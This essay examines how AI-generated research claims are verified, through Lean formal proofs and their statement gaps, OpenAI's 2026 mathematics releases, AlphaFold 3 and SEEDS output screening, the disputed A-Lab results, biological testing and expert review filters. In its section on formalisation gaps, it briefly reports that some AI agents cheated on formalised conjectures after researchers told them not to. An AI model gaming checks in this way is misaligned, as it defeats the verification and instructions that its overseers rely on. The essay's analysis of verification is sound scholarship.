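The kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the one people had in mind. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of certain numbers. Aristotle's version counts 1 as a power, which makes the problem much easier. Its proof did not settle the version that excludes 1, which appears in a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues.

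When a system searches through many problems, such mismatches are more common among its successes than among all the problems it tried. Suppose people formalise 100 open problems and accidentally make five of them easy. A system proves all five and 20% of the other 95. Five of its 24 valid proofs, or 21%, are then of the wrong statement. Aletheia wrote its answers to the Erdős problems in ordinary language, and most of the correct ones had the same fault. Google DeepMind has also found that some AI agents cheated on formalised conjectures after researchers had told them not to.

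A statement can also look right but depend on a wrong definition. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. The risk is greater when Lean's main library, Mathlib, lacks a concept and someone has to define it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which tested a model on 100 conjectures, notes that a Lean file could not directly state that an object was a "stationary integral varifold", a generalised kind of surface. It calls the distance between the original mathematics and the Lean version the "transcription gap". For several counterexamples, it gives details that readers can check by hand.

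No major AI-generated result is yet known to rest on a wrong definition, but finding such an error would take someone who knows both the subject and Lean. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes such a check on a theorem about quantum computation, for which language-model agents wrote all the code. The research team and one author of the original paper read the main theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic terms, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended conditions.

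Added assumptions are easier to find. A user can declare an *axiom*, which Lean accepts without proof, or leave the placeholder "sorry" where a proof should be. One Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and most of Mathlib needs only three. But an assumption can also be part of the theorem, as in "if this difficult lemma holds, then the conjecture is true". The command does not list such conditions, so somebody has to read the theorem's statement.

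The proof in a paper can also differ from the one the kernel checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof is valid even though the original proof is wrong.

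### OpenAI's ten results and the August audit

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of both.

OpenAI's release passed the easier tests. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, the ten main files contain no placeholders and no added axioms. OpenAI also listed the 12 main formal statements separately, so readers could find them without searching the proofs.

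People have to read only the formal statements, which are much shorter than the proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured about 20.6 megabytes of proof files and 56 kilobytes of statements, so people read only about 0.26% of the code. Judging whether a statement expresses the intended claim is harder. One of the results disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain groups are determined by algebras built from them. A specialist in these algebras who also reads Lean fluently might need days to confirm that the 223 lines of its formal statement express the conjecture.

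Reviewers also examined the readable manuscripts, and one reviewer appeared to have found a serious mistake, as described in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). The suspected mistake was in a chapter on games for two players who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles. The chapter proves that the players' chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. An early audit reported that a condition in one lemma was reversed, because it used the probability of winning a game where the proof needed the probability of losing.

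The manuscript was right. It marked "losing" with a bar over a symbol, and the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The flaw the reviewers found was real in the extracted formula but absent from the one OpenAI wrote. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Accounts that still list the reversed condition as an error are out of date.

If the mistake had been real, the Lean certificate would still have been valid, because the kernel checks only the formal proof, not the manuscript. Readers would have had a guaranteed theorem with a faulty published argument, and anyone who reused the lemma could have made an error.

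The audit drew on 18 assessments covering all ten chapters and found no confirmed serious error in a main result. One reviewer asked for major revision of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture because several steps were too compressed to check. The depth of checking varied, and the 18 assessments did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers. Sienicki and Sienicki also took part in the reviews they summarise, including the one with the missing bar.

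Later research supports some of the results in other ways. One of OpenAI's theorems shows that a problem about grids of points is hard to solve even approximately, and a later paper claims a stronger version. If that version is correct and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's theorem follows from it, even if the original manuscript contains errors.

A formal proof can give mathematicians confidence in a result without helping them understand it. One of the proofs extends earlier work by Henry Yuen, who presumed the proof was correct partly because it had been formalised. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that the formalisation gave him no understanding, and complains that the manuscript introduces the crucial idea without explanation.

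The kernel also cannot check whether a result is new or properly credits earlier work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that such a flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. This would settle the problem by proving two of its four official versions, C and D. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

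OpenAI says its agents needed about 88 hours to find the proof. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to formalise and verify it.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two proofs differ. In one lemma, the paper controls a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different formulas to bound the effect of pressure, and different arguments to prove those bounds.

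The Lean proof does not use the paper's versions of the bounds, so these differences do not undermine the formal theorem. However, the certificate is not evidence that each lemma in the paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong, but they want it to go through the same peer review as any other.

They also show that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully, but people can still compare an individual paper with a formal proof.

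*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that runs two separate checks. An ordinary program traces whether the Lean proof is complete, and a language model checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper under review. The language model can be wrong, so a laboratory that uses such a tool needs to measure how often the model misses known mismatches.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also describes a separate dispute over credit, in which the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

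### What 17 hours means for the cost of checking

If OpenAI's figures are right, formalising this proof took about a fifth as long as finding it. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimated that the same job would take people 132,800 hours. That is about 66 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

Seventeen hours is elapsed time, which does not show how much computing the job used. A commenter on Cook's article put the cost at $1–2 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of human labour, but gave no source. At $1.5 million, formalisation would be too expensive for most results. By Kuhle's formula, if the gain from a correct claim equals the loss from a wrong one, checking can be worthwhile only when each is above $3 million. Shorter proofs should cost far less. The repository for the ten August results records a total of one week of elapsed time.

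Cheaper formalisation makes inferences easier to check, but specialists still have to check that the formal statement is the right one. Developers also have less excuse for publishing a proof without formalising it first, and OpenAI published hundreds of proofs a month after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

### The release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of related results, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

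About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without formal proofs could contain errors. It promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) says the panel grew out of the tension over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. More than 8,000 mathematicians had signed a statement saying that OpenAI released the result too quickly to write it up properly or cite earlier work. On 29 September, the panel recommended that AI companies disclose more about how they obtain results, including which model they used. International Business Times' *OpenAI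 Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel said the October release includes solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but has not endorsed them. OpenAI did not name the model or publish its prompts.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation.

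Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the flaws, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Infobae also cites a report in The Conversation that OpenAI corrected other manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions.

### Why three in 722 is not an error rate

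The three withdrawals show that at least 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts were seriously wrong. A total error rate that low would be excellent for unreviewed mathematics, but the withdrawals reflect only the errors that people had found after one day. Nobody has published how many manuscripts specialists had closely checked by then. If they had checked 30, including the three withdrawn, the error rate in the checked group would be 10%, compared with 1% if they had checked 300.

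Adding the 14 revised manuscripts raises the figure to 2.4%, but that is not an error rate either, because some of the revisions repaired proofs while others only clarified assumptions. The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake. Manuscripts that share a construction can fail together, so the number of manuscripts may be a poor measure of how often the model makes a new mistake.

The figure also mixes results that Lean has checked with results it has not. To show why this matters, the table treats each of the 372 groups as one result and *assumes* that 1% of the formalised results and 10% of the others are wrong.

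| | Results | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalised | 156 | 2 | 1% |
| Not formalised | 216 | 22 | 10% |
| All | 372 | 23 | 6% |

(The numbers of wrong results do not add up exactly because of rounding.) A reader with a tolerance of 5% would have to reject the whole collection, but could use the 156 formalised results if they were labelled. Each claim needs its own label, because a manuscript with a formalised main theorem may contain other claims that have not been formalised.

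The release also cannot show how often the model is wrong when it claims a proof. According to International Business Times, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. If the model produced false proofs for some of the remaining problems, nobody outside the company can count them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

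OpenAI could estimate the error rate of the manuscripts that lack formal proofs by paying specialists to check a random sample. If three of 30 were wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 27%. That range is wide, but much more informative than the number of withdrawals.

### Publishing before checking

OpenAI never stated an error tolerance, but its decision to publish implies that it accepted an unknown chance of error in more than half of the main results in exchange for making them public sooner. That choice is easiest to defend if readers treat the manuscripts as candidates to pursue, since a mathematician may find a useful idea in an unchecked proof even if one step fails. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

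An early release also lets many specialists look for errors at once, using the labels to decide where to look. If OpenAI had waited to formalise everything, correct results might have stayed private for months. Mathlib may lack the definitions needed to formalise results in some subjects. The harm from a wrong theorem in pure mathematics is usually small at first, and the versions on GitHub record corrections.

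Critics object to who has to do the checking. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. According to Fakti.bg, the association questioned a publication model in which a company releases a huge number of machine-generated texts and people start checking them only afterward.

The Leiden Declaration predates the release but raises similar concerns. An international group of mathematicians published it in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. According to noze's summary, it warns of convincing proofs with almost invisible errors, missing credit for earlier work, and dependence on closed and expensive systems. It also warns of companies announcing results through press releases instead of journals, and researchers choosing questions because they are easy to automate.

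Readers can ignore most unverified manuscripts, but a doctoral student who has spent two years on one of the problems has to study the claimed proof or risk duplicating it, even if it is labeled as unchecked. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof. Others had trouble just reading the material. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

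The formal proofs are not always easier to learn from. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured the Lean proofs in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Intermediate claims made 40% of these proofs longer, compared with 13% of those in Mathlib. Human mathematicians usually state an intermediate claim to shorten the argument or help explain it.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suggested first releasing the manuscripts that Lean had verified. This is a better policy for results that others are likely to build on, because formalisation would probably have exposed the sign error before it reached two more manuscripts. People would still have to check the formal statements and the written explanations. For results too expensive to formalise, OpenAI could publish an error rate from a random sample and pay the specialists who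 check them. It has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results, which could move some of the cost back to the company, but it has set no dates.

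## Checking results against experiment and established theory

Researchers studying proteins, storms or new materials compare a model's output with what they already know about the subject, and then with experiments, because Lean cannot check claims in these fields. Each comparison has its own miss rate and false alarm rate.

### How AlphaFold 3 screens its own output

AlphaFold 3 is a *diffusion model*. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step until they form a molecule. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that each finished structure has sharp local detail, such as realistic bond geometry, even when the model's placement of the atoms is uncertain, so a wrong structure can look as precise as a right one.

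The compact folds that it sometimes invents for stretches of protein with no stable shape, called *intrinsically disordered* regions, are an example. AlphaFold 2 drew these regions as loose ribbons that specialists could recognise. AlphaFold 3's developers used four safeguards:

1. **Training.** They added structures predicted by an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, which usually shows disordered regions as long loops. AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same, which greatly reduced the invented structure but did not eliminate it.
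2. **Several attempts.** They normally run the model from five random starting points and generate five structures from each, which gives 25 candidates.
3. **Ranking.** A separate part of the network predicts how accurate each candidate is. The ranking formula combines this prediction with rules from chemistry. It marks down candidates with overlapping atoms, and favours those with more surface exposed to the surrounding liquid, because disordered regions tend to stay extended.
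4. **Labelling.** The winning structure comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each atom, called pLDDT. Invented regions usually score very low, so a researcher can disregard them and still use the rest.

Rathkopf points out that the part that predicts accuracy is trained on a different task from the part that generates structures. It compares generated structures with experimentally determined ones, so it can detect errors that the generating part makes repeatedly.

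Confidence scores are useful only if they track accuracy. Abramson and colleagues tested them on structures released from May 2022 onward, after the model's training data ended in September 2021. Predictions with higher confidence were more accurate, but the test included proteins similar to ones in the training data, so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar proteins. Rathkopf cites a separate test in which low scores correctly identified disordered regions in proteins that the model had not trained on.

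For antibodies attached to their targets, the top-ranked structure also kept getting more accurate as the developers raised the number of starting points from five to 1,000. This was a demanding test of the ranking, because if it had favoured errors that merely looked good, a larger search would have made such an error more likely to rank first. Predictions for other kinds of molecule did not improve as much.

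Some errors still get through the ranking, which cannot remove a fault that every candidate shares. Many molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, and a drug may work in only one. The developers penalised the wrong form heavily in the ranking, but it still appeared in 4.4% of predictions on a benchmark of proteins with small molecules attached.

Checking a predicted structure against the rules of chemistry cannot reveal an error if the structure is possible but wrong. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs target, has an open shape on its own and a closed shape when a drug binds to it. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. The closed shape breaks no chemical rule, so people could recognise the error only because experiments had already revealed the open one.

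### Limiting the weight of each forecast

Weather forecasters cannot mark the wrong parts of a forecast in advance, but they can avoid relying on any single one. They run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the whole set, called an *ensemble*, to estimate probabilities. Each run is expensive, so the main American system produces only 31 forecasts at a time. That is too few for rare events. With N forecasts, the typical relative error in an estimated probability p is about

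√[(1 − p)/(pN)]

For an event with a probability of 1%, bringing this error down to 10% takes about 10,000 forecasts.

*SEEDS* (Li, Carver and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google diffusion model that takes two of the 31 official weather forecasts and generates hundreds or thousands more, producing 512 in under three minutes. In July 2022, temperatures near Lisbon rose higher than any of the 31 official forecasts had predicted a week earlier. Ensembles of 16,384 generated forecasts did include temperatures that high. A filter that rejected everything outside the range of the official forecasts would have rejected the generated forecasts that got the temperatures right.

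A generated forecast can also be physically impossible. In Rathkopf's example, the temperature of a layer of air determines how thick it must be to produce a given drop in pressure, so a model could generate a temperature and a pressure that are each plausible but cannot occur together. Li and colleagues checked that the generated weather maps had realistic patterns and correlations, but according to Rathkopf, they acknowledge that they cannot rule out hallucinations in individual forecasts.

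In an ensemble of 512 forecasts, one faulty forecast changes an estimated probability by at most 0.2 percentage points. Rathkopf notes that a large ensemble limits the effect of faults only if they are not too common or too correlated. Suppose 5% of the forecasts are faulty and all of them wrongly show extreme heat. If the true probability is 30%, the ensemble will give about 33.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true probability is 1%, it will give about 6%. Such faults therefore distort estimates most for rare events, which are the main reason for generating so many forecasts.

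Forecasters therefore also have to test the ensemble as a whole. Li and colleagues trained the model on data from 2000 to 2019 and compared its forecasts for 2022 with a detailed reconstruction of that year's weather. For extreme events, it did about as well as the full set of 31 official forecasts and far better than the two it started from. The longest forecasts covered 16 days, so forecasters can soon check them against the actual weather. Li and colleagues also hope to extend climate projections in this way, but people have to rely on a projection for 2080 long before they can check it.

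### What a filter throws away

AlphaFold 3's filters use knowledge of chemistry. A laboratory that lacks such knowledge might discard outputs that do not resemble its data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this approach with a small model trained on simple images. Each training image contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the images the model generated repeated a shape.

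Aithal and colleagues define hallucinations by how improbable they are in the real data, but their filter detects them indirectly. As a diffusion model removes noise, it repeatedly predicts the finished image. They found that these predictions usually settled down for good images but kept changing for hallucinated ones, so their filter discards outputs whose predictions vary too much.

| Test | Hallucinations removed | Good outputs kept |
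|---|---|---|
| Numbers from three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points from a grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Images of simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

The results for hands, the only realistic test, were much worse. Of the 128 generated images with a reported label, 40 (31%) had the wrong number of fingers. At the rates in the table, the filter would cut that share to about 10%.

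All outputs outside the real data were counted as wrong in the experiments, so the results cannot test Rathkopf's objection that such a filter would also remove discoveries. The filter may not remove every discovery, since it measures instability rather than unfamiliarity. But if a model generates 50 hallucinations and 10 real discoveries, and the filter removes 95% of each, the laboratory will keep an average of 2.5 hallucinations and 0.5 discoveries.

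A laboratory could measure this loss before using such a filter. It could leave a known family of molecules out of the training data, let the model generate candidates, and count how many members of that family the filter discards.

Filters based on theory can reject discoveries too. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw that an alloy's diffraction pattern had tenfold symmetry, which crystallographers thought was impossible for a crystal. The eminent chemist Linus Pauling never accepted Shechtman's interpretation. Shechtman had found quasicrystals, in which atoms have an orderly arrangement that never exactly repeats, and he received a Nobel Prize in 2011. A program that deleted results with forbidden symmetries would have deleted his. In the OPERA experiment, by contrast, the theory was right, and a loose cable had contributed to the anomalous result. A laboratory can set aside results that contradict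 theory and repeat the most important ones, instead of deleting them all.

### When the experiment's own check fails

An experiment is only as reliable as the method used to interpret its result. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes and heats powders to make compounds that calculations predict to be stable. In 2023 its developers reported in Nature that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets (71%) in 17 days.

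To identify a product, the A-Lab passed X-rays through the powder. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, producing a pattern of peaks. Software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target and adjusted the expected pattern to fit the measured one as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. The laboratory counted a synthesis as successful if the software estimated that more than half of the product was the target.

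The chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London soon criticised the results on X. In 2024 Leeman, Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues published a detailed critique in PRX Energy, concluding that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated fits were unreliable. They also thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which some elements share positions at random, whereas the calculations had assumed that each element has its own positions.

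The ordered and disordered versions of a compound are hard to tell apart in a powder pattern. Their main peaks can be nearly the same, and the ordered version may differ only by some small extra peaks. A good match to the main peaks is therefore likely whether or not the laboratory has made the new compound.

If the critics are right, all 58 claims to have made a new compound would have been false and the check passed 41 of them, so the reported success rate of 71% would be the share of false claims that the check failed to catch.

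Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) reports that Nature has since published a formal correction in which the developers revised the paper's status and acknowledged its limitations. Soon after describing the correction, the article praises what appears to be the same 2023 paper as a success for human checking, which shows how a disputed result can stay in circulation.

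The robots had produced real powders and real X-ray data, so more experiments of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. A few specialists could have looked for it by examining a random sample of the X-ray patterns before publication.

### Why biology is harder

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and the search for better computer programs, where a system can often check a candidate almost immediately and at negligible cost. In biology, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A drug that works on cells in a dish may fail in patients, and a badly run cell experiment may suggest that a drug doesn't work when it would work in patients.

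Suppose 10% of a system's hypotheses about a disease are right, and each experiment passes 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If the experiments fail independently, the results are:

| Experiments passed | Share of passing hypotheses that are wrong | Share of right hypotheses that have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | 77% | 80% |
| 3 | 32% | 51% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |

A laboratory with an error tolerance of 9% would need to run five experiments in a row. These would take ten months at two months each, and two thirds of the correct hypotheses would fail at least one of them.

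Developers want AI systems that propose a hypothesis, learn from the experiment and propose a better one. A misleading result can misdirect such a system for months. Zitnik and colleagues describe a setup where scientists choose the experiments and the AI system keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record would also help the laboratory count its failures, which it must do to control the false discovery rate.

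Generated data is tempting because experiments are expensive. In *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, Burger (2026) asks how researchers can use generative models in large-scale studies of genes, proteins and other molecules without letting an unnoticed hallucination lead to a false discovery. The danger is greater when researchers use a model's output as evidence than when they use it only to suggest hypotheses to test.

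For example, suppose a study of ten patients finds a difference that chance could easily explain, with a p-value of 0.3. The researchers train a model on those patients and use it to generate 90 synthetic patients who show the same difference. If they analyse all 100 as if they were real, the p-value falls to about 0.001, although they have learned nothing new about the disease.

Burger suggests safer uses for generated data, such as adding to a healthy comparison group. He argues that hallucinations would usually make this group more varied, so researchers would miss some real effects but not invent false ones. Whether this holds depends on how the model fails. Suppose a measurement counts as unusual if it falls outside the range that covers 95% of the generated healthy samples. If those samples vary 40% more than real ones, the false-positive rate drops from 5% to about 0.6%. If they vary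 30% less, it rises to about 17%. Researchers should therefore compare the spread of generated and real samples before combining them.

Generated errors can also enter a study when no one intends to create data. In *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026), Burger says the usual problem is real data that a model has distorted during processing. For instance, many instruments leave gaps in their measurements, and researchers use models to fill them. *From descriptive to generative* (2026), a review of methods for mapping gene activity across tissue, recommends independent validation before treating these filled-in signals as discoveries. A laboratory can make validation easier by keeping the raw data and marking every value that a model supplied.

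### What an experiment can confirm about a discovery

As with ripasudil, an experiment can confirm a biological claim without showing that it is new. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory, where Claude agents read papers and form hypotheses that human scientists test. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), a system of 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing method CRISPR.

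Some biologists objected. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding strange genes beside repeated sequences is often the easy part. The history of CRISPR supports this. Researchers in Japan reported the repeats in 1987, but experiments didn't show that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007, and scientists didn't turn the system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA until 2012.

A research group in Copenhagen raised a different objection. According to The New York Times, the group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the agents' result may be correct but not new, and the agents may not have reached it independently. The group's account alone does not prove that the agents used its findings.

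Anthropic's announcement involves several claims that need different checks:

| Claim | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The repeats are there | Anyone can search the DNA sequences |
| The enzyme has a certain function | Laboratory experiments |
| Nobody knew about the system | A literature search and enquiries to specialists |
| The agents found it independently | Records of what the agents and their models had seen |

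A laboratory experiment addresses only the second claim. A literature search can miss unpublished work, so a company that wants a low error rate for claims of novelty has to ask the people most likely to know about such work. A researcher who wants to use the enzyme cares far more about its function than about who found it, while a funder deciding whether AI agents can make discoveries without help cares most about the last two claims.

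### How severe a test is

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe* test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. By this standard, the A-Lab's X-ray patterns were good evidence that it had made crystals of roughly the right kind, but poor evidence that the crystals were new compounds.

Severity is closely related to the miss rate. If a test passes only 5% of wrong claims, a wrong claim has a 95% chance of failing it. But a miss rate is an average over many kinds of error, and a test can be severe for one kind and useless for another. Suppose a check misses 1% of impure samples and 90% of disordered ones. If nine tenths of the wrong samples are impure and the rest are disordered, the overall miss rate is about 10%, which seems acceptable, but a chemist worried about disorder should still ignore a pass.

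The same evidence can test one claim severely and another hardly at all:

| Evidence | Claim it tests well | Claim it barely tests |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3's ranking improves with more candidates | The ranking can pick out accurate antibody structures | The ranking works as well for other molecules |
| SEEDS forecasts match the weather of 2022 | Its probabilities are useful in similar conditions | Its probabilities hold in a much warmer climate |
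| An X-ray pattern has the expected main peaks | The powder contains a crystal of about the right structure | Each element occupies the predicted positions |
| An enzyme cuts DNA in a test tube | The enzyme can cut DNA | The enzyme does this inside a living cell |

A claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable. If true hypotheses are rare enough, as in the worst of Alexander's boxes, most hypotheses that pass will be false. Critics such as the philosopher Colin Howson have used examples like this against Mayo. She replies that the share of true hypotheses in some larger group is not the probability that a particular hypothesis is true, and that severity measures how well a claim has been tested. A laboratory with an error tolerance to meet needs to know both the share of true hypotheses among those it tests and how severely each one has been tested.

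To design a severe test, researchers look for a result they would expect if the claim is true but not if the most likely alternative is true. The A-Lab's developers could have looked for the small extra peaks that an ordered crystal produces. Biologists who think an enzyme cuts DNA can disable the part they believe does the cutting and see whether the cutting stops. If it continues, something else in the sample is probably responsible.

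Researchers can do this only if they know the likely alternatives. Chemists could find fault with the A-Lab's results because they already knew that elements often share positions. AlphaFold 3's developers could write a rule about disordered regions because biologists had studied them for decades. Rathkopf accepts this limit on his own argument.

The philosopher Ramón Alvarado argues that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, which is not generally possible with a neural network. Rathkopf answers that it is enough to know the subject and to know the conditions in which the model fails. This works for AlphaFold 3 but offers little help to a laboratory in a new field, where neither is known.

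Such a laboratory can still severely test a narrower claim. It may not know how a compound acts on a cancer cell, but it can send coded samples of the compound and a harmless substitute to two other laboratories and see whether the cells die only when they receive the compound. If only the compound kills the cells, the laboratory can accept that effect and treat the AI system's explanation as a hypothesis to test further.

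## Expert and AI review when there are too few checkers

When researchers have no proof assistant or decisive experiment, somebody has to read the work, and there are rarely enough people who can. Suppose an AI system gives a laboratory 500 candidate solutions a month, of which five are correct, and the laboratory's specialists have time to review 15. If they pick at random, they will find a correct solution about once every seven months. Doubling the system's output would not help, because they could still review only 15. The laboratory has to decide which candidates people should read, what software can check first, and what it can conclude about the candidates nobody reads.

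### What human reviewers miss

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites two trials in which researchers planted errors in papers and sent the papers to reviewers. On average, the reviewers found 2 of 8 errors in one trial and 2.6 of 9 in the other, so they missed more than 70%. At a miss rate of 75%, three independent reviewers would together still miss 42% of the errors. These figures may understate how well reviewers judge a whole paper, because someone who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest.

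A convincing AI-generated proof may be harder to review than an ordinary paper. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helps organise First Proof, said "it takes a lot of time to figure out if there is a mistake" in such proofs (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Many mathematicians now ask language models to check proofs, but Castelvecchi reports that the models miss many errors and flag some that don't exist. Two amateurs who work on Erdős problems routinely make ChatGPT look for errors in its own proof and try again until it finds none. This process can favour proofs whose errors ChatGPT cannot detect.

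Reviewers also tend to trust automated output too much. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Reviewers who see an AI system's verdict may therefore repeat its mistakes. A laboratory can reduce this risk by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the verdict.

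Leonel da Silva and colleagues connect over-reliance to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued that automation leaves operators to watch for rare, serious failures while they lose the skills to deal with them. A specialist who only approves AI-written analyses may likewise get worse at recognising a bad one. Worry about hallucinations does not seem to deter researchers from using AI. In surveys by the publisher Wiley, the share of researchers worried about them rose from 51% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, while the share using AI rose from 45% to 62%.

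### Filtering solutions before experts read them

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed a filter called OSVerify to reduce the number of wrong solutions that experts have to read. They reasoned that a model may find it easier to judge a specific objection than to search a whole solution for mistakes. OSVerify works in four steps:

1. **Splitting.** A language model divides the solution into two parts and then divides each part again, unless a part is too simple to split. This produces up to seven overlapping pieces, including the whole solution.
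2. **Proposing errors.** For each piece, the model lists specific errors and explains why each would invalidate the solution. It sees the full solution every time, so it does not judge a piece out of context.
3. **Judging the errors.** A second step classifies each proposed error as unreal, minor or substantial. The model repeats this judgment 16 times.
4. **Deciding.** OSVerify scores the solution by its most serious error, meaning the one that the model most often called substantial. It rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

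Experts do not judge the proposed errors. They read only the solutions that pass.

The laboratory first chooses the largest false alarm rate it will accept, such as 5%, and then sets the threshold to reject as many wrong solutions as that limit allows. This order makes sense when correct solutions are rare and valuable. If 1% of solutions were correct, a filter judged only on overall accuracy could score 99% by rejecting everything.

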